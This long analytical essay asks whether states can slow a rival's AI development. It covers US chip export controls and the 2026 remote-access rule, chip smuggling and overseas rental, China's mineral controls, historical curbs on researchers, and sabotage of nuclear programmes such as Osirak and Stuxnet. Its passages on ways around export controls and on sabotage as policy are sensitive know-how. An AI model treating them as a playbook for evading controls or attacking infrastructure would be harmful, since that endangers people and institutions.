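| January 2025 | A worldwide licensing system, which the government never enforced |
| January 2026 | Easier licensing of some chips for China |
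| November 2026 | Controls on computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad |

Officials had to revise the first rule within a year. It covered only chips that both calculated quickly and exchanged data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but exchanged data more slowly, and sold them legally in China. DeepSeek later trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

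In October 2023 the bureau replaced connection speed with performance density, which compares a chip's computing power with its size. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to stop resale through intermediaries, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences too. The 2025 decision not to enforce the worldwide system left some doubt about this, but in May 2026 the bureau confirmed that the requirement applied wherever a subsidiary was located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

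The American government has not consistently tried to deny China chips. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that licences for certain chips would be refused and required each application to be judged separately. A seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau could not exceed half of its shipments of that product to customers in the United States, and the buyer had to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips remotely. Because American sales are growing fast, a limit tied to them lets China buy more over time. The limit therefore looks more like a compromise between security and Nvidia's interests than a policy meant above all to slow Chinese AI.

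### Smuggled and rented chips

The largest known diversion case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies computing power to Chinese customers. It has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, according to ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, and American officials suspect that some went to China.

The case also shows how slow enforcement can be. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 but did not ask Nvidia for its sales records until May 2025, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed a month later. In November 2026 the criminal investigation was still open, and Singapore and Malaysia were looking into whether servers shipped to Malaysia had gone on to other countries.

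Chip smuggling is secret, so estimates of its scale vary widely. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Chinese companies could also rent American chips in other countries without smuggling them. The 2023 rules restricted chips sent abroad "for an entity" based in China, but had no explicit provision on chips that a Chinese company used over the internet. Data centres then multiplied in Southeast Asia. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

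According to ChinaTalk's model, chips rented abroad provided about a fifth of China's computing power by November 2026. They made up about a third of the computing power suitable for training the most advanced models, the equivalent of roughly 1.2 million Nvidia H100 chips. In April, ChinaTalk had put their share of all Chinese computing power at more than a third. Such a large change in seven months suggests that both estimates of the overall share are approximate.

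The locations of overseas data centres linked to Chinese tenants are easier to establish than their total capacity. Three sites in the Malaysian state of Johor held about 94 per cent of the capacity that the research group Epoch tracks at these centres. An actor seeking to restrict this supply could target most of it in Johor alone, if Malaysia cooperated or the chip suppliers refused to deliver.

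### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the government made public a rule meant to close the rental route, and it took effect on 19 November. The official text, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes the rule effective on publication in the Federal Register, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms the publication date. Some news reports incorrectly said that the rule took effect immediately.

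Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre if they know it will give Chinese companies access to a "significant volume" of computing power. The rule also covers access by companies based in Macau and in other countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. If a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received its chips, its owner or operator needs the licence. Operators that already serve them have until 17 February 2027 (90 days from the effective date) to get one.

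The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments.

Chip sellers must ask data centres for the results of their customer checks, including who owns each customer. If a data centre refuses to answer, the bureau presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt first. This avoids a common weakness of export controls, which is that suppliers can protect themselves by not asking questions.

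The limit on computing power is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or TPP. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) works out what this means in chips. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. An H100 can perform 989.5 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

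989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

A training run never uses a chip's full speed, because the chip spends part of its time waiting for data. If it uses 40 per cent, the 758 chips together perform about 3.0 × 10¹⁷ operations a second:

758 × 989.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10¹⁷

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the amount of training at which China's draft licensing rules for models would apply, would then take:

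10²⁶ ÷ (3.0 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 10.6 years

An H100 performs twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so the run would take a little over five years. Either way, a cluster this small could not train models of that size fast enough to keep up with the frontier.

However, developers can make strong models with less computing power. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 had taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many had taken far less. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take the 758 chips about a year. Barnett also cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to sixty each year. Even at the slowest of these rates, two years of progress would cut the 10.6-year run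 to about 14 months. The bureau would therefore have to keep lowering the limit to hold back the same abilities.

A company might try to stay under the limit by renting 750 chips in each of twenty data centres. But the rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share work over a network, and the twenty would have to share work to train one large model. Chips answering separate users' questions don't need such links, so it may be easier to stay under the limit by spreading them across data centres.

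Two other gaps are larger. The rule covers only data centres outside the United States, so a Chinese company could apparently still rent chips in Virginia. It also exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that users see. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a technology company with a leading short-video platform, which ChinaTalk says is probably ByteDance. Officials would have to find out whether that company was using the chips to recommend videos or to train a language model.

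The legal basis is also doubtful, much as it was for the June order to Anthropic. The bureau now says that renting chips to Chinese companies has broken the rules since 2023. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had earlier advised that providing computing power was not subject to export rules. The bureau had also supported the bill in Congress to give it power over remote access.

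ChinaTalk estimates that by the end of 2028, China will reach a given level of frontier computing power a little over a month later for every tenth of the rented capacity the rule stops. If the rule stops half, the delay would be five or six months. The delay in what Chinese models can do would probably be shorter, because their developers can also learn from American models.

The rule's effect depends largely on whether officials enforce it. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed the drafting, while the Commerce Department, which has to apply the rule, faced accusations of stalling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned that month after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed. ChinaTalk reports that President Trump successfully pressed the board to reinstate him a week after the rule came out. Suppliers may judge from that intervention how much risk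 they can take.

### What Chinese developers have to work with

Chinese chipmakers have made more progress than many supporters of the controls expected. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by the Chinese foundry SMIC. SMIC made it without EUV machines, using older lithography machines to print parts of the pattern in several passes. Each extra pass takes time and can introduce defects, so the method produces fewer working chips, and each one costs more.

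China's output of AI chips remains much smaller than demand. In June 2025 the Commerce Department's Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, but he also warned that China was catching up quickly. Four times that number would still be less than the 1.2 million H100 equivalents that Chinese companies were renting in November 2026, and Huawei's 2025 chips were weaker than the H100.

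Some of Huawei's supply came from outside China. According to Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, TSMC had made more than two million processors for Huawei's AI chips that were ordered through a different company. The November rule tightens the checks on such orders. TSMC and Samsung have since begun to pause shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and Xiaomi, according to a Financial Times report cited by ChinaTalk. The effect on China could be considerable, because very few other foundries can make advanced chips.

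Chinese developers say that a lack of computing power constrains them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a bigger problem for his company than money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's computing power, while American laboratories could devote far more of theirs to research. Moonshot's decision to stop taking subscriptions for Kimi K3 fits these statements. Developers have reasons to complain of a shortage, since it excuses weaker results and may win them government support. But Moonshot's shortage was probably real, because turning away paying customers loses revenue.

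The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei chips and gone back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. More recently, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, found signs that six leading models from four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's Blackwell chips. ChinaTalk, describing his analysis, notes that Chinese companies could only have rented or smuggled those chips. The export controls had not kept the laboratories from the best hardware, but after four years the laboratories still preferred American chips to any they could buy at home.

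### China's controls on minerals

China has its own chokepoint in refining certain minerals. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets for electric motors, hard drives and weapons. It also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which goes into some specialised chips. Other countries have ore, but China has most of the refineries and the people who know how to run them.

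In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, and later extended the requirement to graphite and antimony. In December 2024, a day after the United States announced its controls on high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them.

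The April controls disrupted car production within weeks. Ford stopped production at its Chicago factory for about a week in May for lack of magnets, and several European suppliers closed production lines. Magnets are a small part of a car's cost, but carmakers can't finish a car without them and usually keep only a small stock.

On 9 October 2025 China announced much broader controls. They covered five more rare earths, and foreign companies would have needed Chinese permission to export some products if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. China would have reviewed applications involving advanced chips individually. The rules resembled the American practice of claiming authority over goods made abroad with American technology.

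Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping reached a truce three weeks later. China suspended the October controls until 10 November 2026 and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States until 27 November 2026. In return, the United States suspended for a year a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of the companies on it. The April licensing of rare earths stayed in force. When the first suspension was due to end, The Korea Times still described a fragile truce, with the two leaders about to meet for the third time that year.

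China's controls on mineral exports won a concession on American export rules within a month, while American controls on chips have not won a similar concession from China. But nobody has shown that the Chinese controls slowed AI. They mostly threatened carmakers and arms manufacturers, and chip factories use so little of these minerals that they can stockpile them.

Buyers found ways around the ban on sales to the United States too. Reuters reported in July 2025 that American imports of antimony from Thailand and Mexico had risen sharply after the ban began, though neither country mines much antimony. The American government also took a stake in MP Materials, which runs a rare earth mine in California, and guaranteed the company a minimum price.

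Japan tried to reduce its dependence on Chinese rare earths after China held up shipments during a territorial dispute in 2010. It financed an Australian producer, Lynas, and developed magnets that needed less of the scarcest metals. The share of its rare earths that came from China fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent over the following decade. Meanwhile, prices collapsed again, and the American company that then owned the California mine went bankrupt in 2015. Substitution is difficult to sustain when the country that restricted supply can resume sales at a low price.

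### Whether denial builds up a rival's industry

Critics of the American controls, including Nvidia's Huang, argue that they will leave China with a chip industry it would not otherwise have had. Before 2022, a Chinese AI company could buy Nvidia's chips and use its software, so it had little reason to put up with a weaker Chinese product. The controls provided Huawei with customers who had to make its chips work. These customers report faults, write software and pay for the next generation of chips, as Nvidia's customers did.

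Export controls do push China to replace foreign chips, but it was already trying to do so. It set up a national semiconductor investment fund in 2014 and made chips a priority of its Made in China 2025 plan the following year. When the United States allowed Nvidia to resume sales of a weaker chip, the H20, in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it, evidently because they wanted domestic suppliers to get the orders. The controls probably sped up a policy that would have continued without them.

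The effect of export controls also depends on which products a government withholds. If it blocks sales of chips but allows sales of the machines that make them, it shields the target country's chipmakers from foreign competition while letting them buy the equipment they need to expand. The United States partly did this. ASML earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024, mostly from older lithography machines that Chinese foundries wanted to get before the rules tightened further. If the government withholds the machines too, Chinese factories still have eager customers but find it much harder to increase production.

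The Soviet Union built a large computer industry under CoCom's export controls, but most of it collapsed in the early 1990s, when buyers could choose Western machines. The controls had given the industry a market free of competitors. Chinese chipmakers face more competition at home and can sell abroad, so they are less likely to collapse in the same way.

Russia, China and Europe obtained satellite navigation after the United States degraded its GPS signal. But a navigation system is good enough once it gives an accurate position, whereas AI developers judge a chip against the newest one their competitors have. If SMIC matches a 2022 processor in 2026, China can run many more useful services, but its developers may still be unable to train frontier models at a competitive cost.

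How much faster self-sufficiency harms the restricting actor depends on whether it arrives before transformative AI. If China has working EUV machines by 2030, as people close to the Shenzhen project expected, it would still need several years to produce advanced chips in large numbers. Someone who expects transformative AI before then might accept the eventual loss of leverage in exchange for the delay. For someone who expects it in the 2040s, the controls would use up the most effective means of restriction long before it was needed.

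## Whether researchers can be cut off or driven out

Unlike an installed chip, an engineer can move to another country and teach people there. Governments have tried to stop their own experts from leaving and to keep foreign experts out. They have also blocked the journals, conferences and websites that experts use to learn from one another.

### What papers leave out

In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories in Britain and North America that were trying to copy a new kind of gas laser. The design was in print, but he found no laboratory that had built a working laser from publications alone. Every successful team had been in contact with someone who already had one. Some builders had left out details, such as the length of a wire, because they didn't know these mattered.

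AI developers need what sociologists call tacit knowledge, skills that people have but can't fully put into words. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers kept while training the language model OPT-175B. Over about two months, they restarted the training by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. An ordinary paper would have given only the final settings and the results. The logbook also suggests that some know-how stays unwritten only because writing it down takes time or would help competitors.

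### Britain's bans on artisans and machines

Britain tried to keep technical knowledge at home during the industrial revolution. A law of 1718 punished anyone who enticed skilled workers to go abroad. A worker who ignored an official warning to come home could lose the right to own or inherit property in Britain. From 1774 Parliament also banned exports of textile machinery, and it later extended the ban to tools for metalworking, papermaking and glassmaking.

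Officials had few ways to recognise an artisan at the dockside, so they relied partly on oaths. *Damming the Flood* (Jeremy, 1977) quotes a letter from Samuel Mearbeck, a cutlery worker who reached Boston with his tools. When American customs officers asked how he had got out without swearing falsely, he answered with a satirical poem that blames whoever demands the oath.

Smugglers also got machines out of Britain, though these were harder to hide than a worker's trade. *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post based on Jeremy's research, describes smugglers loading heavy machinery at major ports and buying insurance against discovery. British diplomats could rarely identify lawbreakers abroad. The exception was an energetic consul in Philadelphia, who once carried his reports to a British ship himself so that American merchants could not intercept them.

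Samuel Slater is the most famous emigrant. He had spent more than six years as an apprentice to Jedediah Strutt, a former partner of Richard Arkwright, whose water-powered spinning machines had made cotton thread cheap. In 1789 Slater sailed for New York without drawings or models. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, owned spinning machines but could not get them to work properly. Slater rebuilt them from memory with local craftsmen, and by the end of 1790 they were spinning cotton by water power.

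Brown's difficulty was common. Buying machines or learning their design was often not enough without experienced workers, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*. This helps explain why Britain restricted workers as well as machines, and why one well-trained emigrant could do so much damage to the policy.

Arkwright had opened his first water-powered mill in 1771, so the Americans were about twenty years behind. The bans can't account for all of this delay, because the two countries were at war for much of the period and American merchants could afterwards buy cheap British cloth. In *British Textile Technology Transmission to the United States*, Jeremy concludes that market forces and technical constraints affected the timing of the transfer, along with the efforts to encourage or prevent it. He doesn't estimate how many years of delay the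 bans caused, and the evidence probably wouldn't support an estimate.

Parliament let artisans emigrate freely from 1824 but restricted machinery exports until 1843. Between those dates, a mechanic could legally go to France and build a machine that his employer might not be allowed to ship there. Jeremy found that the policy became more contradictory and less enforceable over time. Machine tools also came to do work that craftsmen had once done by hand, which made blueprints and equipment more important than they had been in Slater's day.

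### The collapse of international science after 1914

For the British bans, there is no comparison group of similar countries without bans. The First World War is a better test because it cut some scientists off from the work they depended on and hardly affected others.

Before the First World War, the German journal *Zeitschrift für Analytische Chemie* took about 26 days to reach the Harvard library. In 1917 it took about 500. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) calculates these delays from the stamps that librarians put on each issue. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914, but only seven from 1915 to 1918. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott of Germany and its former allies, which officially lasted until June 1926.

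Scientists soon lost track of the other side's research. The share of their citations that went to recent work from the enemy camp fell by about 85 per cent relative to citations to work from their own country. Citations to the other side's prewar papers did not fall in the same way, which suggests that most scientists didn't know about the newer work, rather than that they refused to credit an enemy.

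To measure the effect on output, Iaria and colleagues followed 8,734 scientists who held university posts by 1914. They compared fields that had relied on the best foreign research with fields that had relied on research from home. In American biochemistry, 32 per cent of prewar citations to leading research went to the enemy camp, mostly to Germany. In American biology the figure was 6 per cent. Both groups lived through the same war in the same country, so the difference between the changes in their output is a reasonable estimate of what the lost contact cost:

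(biochemists after 1914 − biochemists before) − (biologists after 1914 − biologists before)

By this measure, each American biochemist published about 0.15 fewer papers a year in leading journals, a fall of about a third. The estimated fall was 55 per cent for Italian physicists, who had depended even more on the other camp. In the most dependent fields, the chance of writing a paper that led to a Nobel Prize nomination fell almost to zero. Later patents also used fewer of the new scientific terms these researchers introduced.

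Most of the harm came from losing access to a small amount of outstanding work. The effect was at least twice as large for scientists who had relied on the most-cited 1 per cent of papers as for those who had relied on the top 3 per cent. It also outlasted the boycott, and the affected fields had still not caught up by 1930. Similarly, some firms never returned to fields that wartime patent secrecy had closed.

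War can damage research in many ways besides delaying journals, but the results held when Iaria and colleagues accounted for deaths in each country and left out chemists, many of whom had worked on poison gas. They could not, however, separate the effect of slow post from that of cancelled meetings. Americans were on the side that organised the boycott, and their biochemists were among those it harmed.

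### Scientists whom Germany dismissed

In April 1933, the Nazi government ordered the dismissal of Jewish civil servants, including university professors. A decade later, Allied bombs destroyed many university buildings. Neither event depended much on the quality of a department's research, so the economist Fabian Waldinger could compare the effects of losing people with those of losing buildings.

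*Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) found that when a department lost 10 per cent of its scientists to dismissals, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much output typically varies). When it lost 10 per cent of its buildings to bombing, output fell by 0.05 standard deviations. Departments recovered from the bombing, but the effect of the dismissals persisted in the long run. Losing a star scientist did the most harm, because stars attract other good scientists.

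Waldinger's ratio of four to one probably overstates the importance of people relative to equipment in a field like frontier AI. Many German scientists of the 1930s could work with a blackboard or a modest laboratory, while a frontier AI developer needs tens of thousands of chips. The ratio is therefore weak support for targeting people instead of equipment to restrict AI.

Roughly nine in ten of the academic chemists whom the Nazis dismissed kept working in other countries. *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention* (Moser, Voena and Waldinger, 2013) traces all 535 academic chemists at German and Austrian universities, 93 of whom were dismissed. Of those 93, 26 went on to work in the United States and 26 in Britain, and smaller groups in other countries bring the total to at least 84.

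American inventors gained from the arrival of German-Jewish émigré chemists. *German-Jewish Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (NBER, 2014) compared 60 patent classes in which the émigrés had worked with 106 in which only other German chemists had. After 1933, patents by American inventors rose 31 per cent more in the émigrés' classes, and patenting there stayed high into the 1950s. Most of the increase came from people new to these fields, and established inventors did not become noticeably more productive.

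Émigrés might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. As a check, Moser and colleagues used the fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933, when they could not have been planning American careers, and found an increase of 71 per cent. The first figure may be too low because Britain hired many of the most prominent exiles and antisemitism kept others out of promising fields in America. The estimate fell most when the economists allowed for how fast each field had already been growing, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

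### Blocked search in China

A government can also isolate researchers without moving them. Google closed its search service in mainland China in 2010 and redirected users to Hong Kong. In 2014, the Chinese authorities blocked its remaining services. Chinese inventors could still use domestic search engines, but these covered foreign science less well.

Zheng and Wang (2020) compared patents from China before and after the 2014 block with similar patents from nearby economies, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. After the block, Chinese inventors drew less on ideas far from their own speciality. The decline was largest in fields close to science and smallest among inventors with many collaborators, who could presumably ask a colleague instead. Zheng and Wang also found that the inventions' economic value fell.

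*Information Accessibility and Corporate Innovation* (Kong, Lin, Wei and colleagues, 2022) studies the 2010 closure and finds a large and lasting fall in the amount and quality of innovation at Chinese companies that relied on foreign knowledge. These companies cited fewer foreign patents, and the effect was stronger in regions with their own web filters. The government harmed its own inventors, apparently as a side effect of controlling what citizens could read.

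### Loss at home and loss to the world

These studies mostly compare one group of researchers with another, so none of them measures how much the whole world lost. If American biochemists fell a third behind biologists, some of the missing work may have appeared in other fields or countries. Chinese companies that missed an idea after 2010 might have lost a market to a Korean firm that found it.

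After the dismissals, German departments declined for decades, while American chemistry gained. World output probably fell less than German output, and in some fields it may have risen, because the émigrés trained Americans who would otherwise have worked on something else. But moving interrupted careers, and many exiles spent years looking for a post.

Researchers who immigrate don't always increase the total amount of research. Moser and colleagues cite a study by Borjas and Doran of the Soviet mathematicians who came to the United States after the Soviet Union collapsed. American mathematicians in the same fields published less afterwards, possibly because the newcomers competed with them for jobs and journal space. The same could happen in research on how to use a fixed supply of chips.

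A state that wants to slow a technology everywhere gains little by driving researchers out, unless other countries refuse to take them. One example is Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist who had helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in the United States. American officials suspected him of being a communist, revoked his security clearance in 1950 and kept him under partial house arrest for five years. They let him leave for China in 1955, and he went on to lead its missile programme.

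Cutting communication is a better way to reduce total research output, since it makes researchers on both sides less productive without moving experts from one side to the other. It also harms the restricting country, as the American biochemists found.

### Limits on AI researchers

In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. The officials feared that travellers might reveal China's progress, or that the American government might detain an executive as a bargaining chip. People who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and brief officials afterwards. The news site The Information reported that DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a general travel ban.

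The American chip controls of October 2022 also required American citizens and permanent residents to get a licence before helping advanced Chinese chip factories, even when no American goods were involved. Equipment makers pulled engineers out of Chinese plants within days. But such rules apply to only some of the people who have the knowledge. According to Reuters, former ASML engineers built a prototype lithography machine in Shenzhen, and one recruit received a generous signing bonus and an identity card in a false name.

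American visa policy has been less consistent. A 2020 proclamation bars Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support their country's military technology. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students in critical fields, but by August President Trump was talking about admitting 600,000 Chinese students. In September he imposed a $100,000 fee on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled foreign workers. The following month China introduced a visa for young science graduates that requires no job offer.

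Investigations can push people out without any change in visa rules. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department's China Initiative looked for economic espionage and for academics who had hidden their links with China. Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities. Seventy-two per cent said they did not feel safe as researchers, and 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and many of those who had thought about leaving may never do so.

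The best-known data on where AI researchers go come from MacroPolo, a research group that tracked people with papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

| Share of top researchers | 2019 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| First degree in China | 29% | 47% |
| First degree in the United States | 20% | 18% |
| Working in China | 11% | 28% |
| Working in the United States | 59% | 42% |

China was therefore keeping more of its graduates before the visa measures of 2025. Chinese researchers already in America have mostly stayed. The Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found in 2025 that of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American universities or companies.

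Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 reported that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States had fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year. If those figures are right, the decline will take years to show in the number working there, because most of the people already there are still in mid-career.

China also depends less on foreign training than it once did. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution examined the careers of more than 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had ever been affiliated with an American institution. Excluding Chinese students from American universities would not have stopped most of DeepSeek's team from learning the field.

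These researchers are also much less isolated than scientists were in 1917. They can read a foreign paper on the day it appears and download the accompanying model. Personal contact matters more for work that closed laboratories no longer publish, and companies know this. In 2025 Business Insider reported that Google DeepMind was using contracts that kept some departing staff in Britain from joining a competitor for up to a year. A year is about three times as long as the best closed models' lead over open ones, so some of what those employees knew would be out of date before they could use it elsewhere.

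American limits on Chinese researchers would probably slow frontier research most if chip controls were also working. A specialist who leaves a well-equipped laboratory in California for one in Beijing that is short of chips can run fewer experiments, so some of their work doesn't get done. If the Beijing laboratory has enough chips, most of the work continues there.

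## Whether sabotage can hold back other countries' projects

A state that can't keep chips and experts from a rival may try to wreck what the rival builds with them. Governments have attacked nuclear programmes several times, using bombs and computer worms, and by killing scientists. Open software and commercial data centres have also been attacked in recent years, though neither attack was clearly meant to slow research.

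### The bombing of Osirak

In 1975 France agreed to supply Iraq with a research reactor known as Osirak. Israel feared that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb, and on 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed it before it began operating. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, later estimated that the raid had delayed Iraq's programme by as much as 15 years.

That figure depends partly on how much plutonium the reactor could have made. Reiter gives several estimates in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. Even the most compact bomb designs need about five kilograms of plutonium.

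| Source of the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi scientists | 2 kg | 2½ years |
| French officials | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli officials | 8 kg | 7½ months |

Reiter doubts that Iraq could have got even this far. French technicians worked at the reactor, and diverting enough plutonium for one bomb would have meant moving highly radioactive rods in or out of the pool about 1,200 times. If the technicians had noticed, France could have stopped supplying fuel.

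After the raid, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading physicist he had imprisoned, to work on a secret bomb. Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used new Iraqi sources and found that the raid set off a new covert weapons programme but also forced Iraq to take a slower and more difficult technical route. Iraq was still close to being able to build a bomb by 1991.

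Defenders of the raid note that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War interrupted its work in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraqi scientists had not yet solved several bomb design problems, which would have delayed them whether they used plutonium or uranium. He also mentions a claim that Saddam had already ordered a bomb in December 1979. If so, some of the program's later growth might have happened without the raid, but the claim comes from a defector whom a former weapons inspector accused of exaggerating.

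Within ten weeks of Israel's 1981 raid on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, the State Department's intelligence branch called the setback temporary and warned that the raid might have increased Iraq's interest in a bomb, according to The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021). Inspectors who entered Iraq after the Gulf War were shocked by how much it had built in secret.

### Other attacks on nuclear facilities

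Because one case can't show what usually happens, the political scientists Sarah Kreps and Matthew Fuhrmann compared attacks on nuclear programmes in *Attacking the Atom* to examine whether bombing affects the spread of nuclear weapons. There are few cases to compare. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts just over a dozen attacks since 1941 on facilities or materials in countries without nuclear weapons, several of them during wider wars.

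The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 brief by Braut-Hegghammer, lists only three targeted campaigns: Osirak, the wartime attacks on a Norwegian plant that made heavy water for Germany, and Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected reactor in Syria. The German bomb project had weaknesses besides its shortage of heavy water. As far as outsiders know, Syria has not rebuilt the suspected reactor.

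Braut-Hegghammer suggests that the effect depends on how advanced the target is. A country at an early stage may find rebuilding too expensive, or may not find another foreign supplier. A country that has mastered the whole process can rebuild sooner and is more committed to doing so, and the attack may persuade its leaders that they need a weapon to prevent another attack. If the same is true of AI, sabotage would delay the most capable developers least.

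Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* examined every case from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to attack when they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. The countries they bombed may therefore already have been unusually committed to their nuclear programmes, which makes the later growth of those programmes weaker evidence that bombing backfires.

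### Stuxnet

In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a computer worm that had apparently damaged uranium-enriching centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. Experts generally believe the United States and Israel made it. The New York Times reported in 2012 that Obama administration officials thought the worm had set Iran's nuclear program back by 18 months to two years.

Outside analysts found a smaller effect. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* concludes that the worm failed if its makers wanted to destroy every centrifuge at the plant. If they wanted to break a limited number without being detected, it may have worked for a while. A report by the same institute, quoted in the Iran Times, found that the worm had slowed the plant's expansion in 2010 but had not delayed the build-up of low-enriched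 uranium. Some of the lost time came from Iran shutting down many groups of centrifuges for months, probably to limit the damage.

Barzashka (2013) goes further in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, arguing that Stuxnet may have helped Iran on balance. According to a summary of her case in Physics Today, *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), the worm exposed weaknesses that Iran might otherwise have missed, and Iran had more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels after the worm was discovered. But these increases don't show that the attack helped Iran, because the programme might have expanded even faster without it.

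The disagreement is partly about what to measure. An attack can delay the installation of new machines by a year or more while the existing ones keep producing. An AI developer that lost one data centre could similarly fall behind on its next model while still selling its current one.

### The strikes on Iran in 2025

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites and destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. President Trump said the programme had been "obliterated", but an early report by the Defense Intelligence Agency found a setback of only a few months, according to Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025).

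American agencies later estimated a somewhat longer delay. Before the strikes they thought Iran could build a bomb within three to six months of deciding to, and afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, according to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026). The midpoints of these ranges are six months apart. A second war began in February 2026, but the estimate was still the same in May, partly because American forces had mostly attacked other targets.

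Six months is the extra time Iran would need to build a bomb after deciding to, though it denies wanting one. The actual delay could be much longer if Iran doesn't rebuild. The agencies' unchanged estimate implies that Iran had recovered little of the lost time in the first ten months.

How far the strikes set back Iran's nuclear program depends largely on what happened to its uranium. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* estimates that Iran could produce enough material for one weapon in one to three months if its enriched uranium survived and it had spare centrifuges. If the strikes destroyed or buried the more highly enriched uranium, Iran would need at least six to twelve months.

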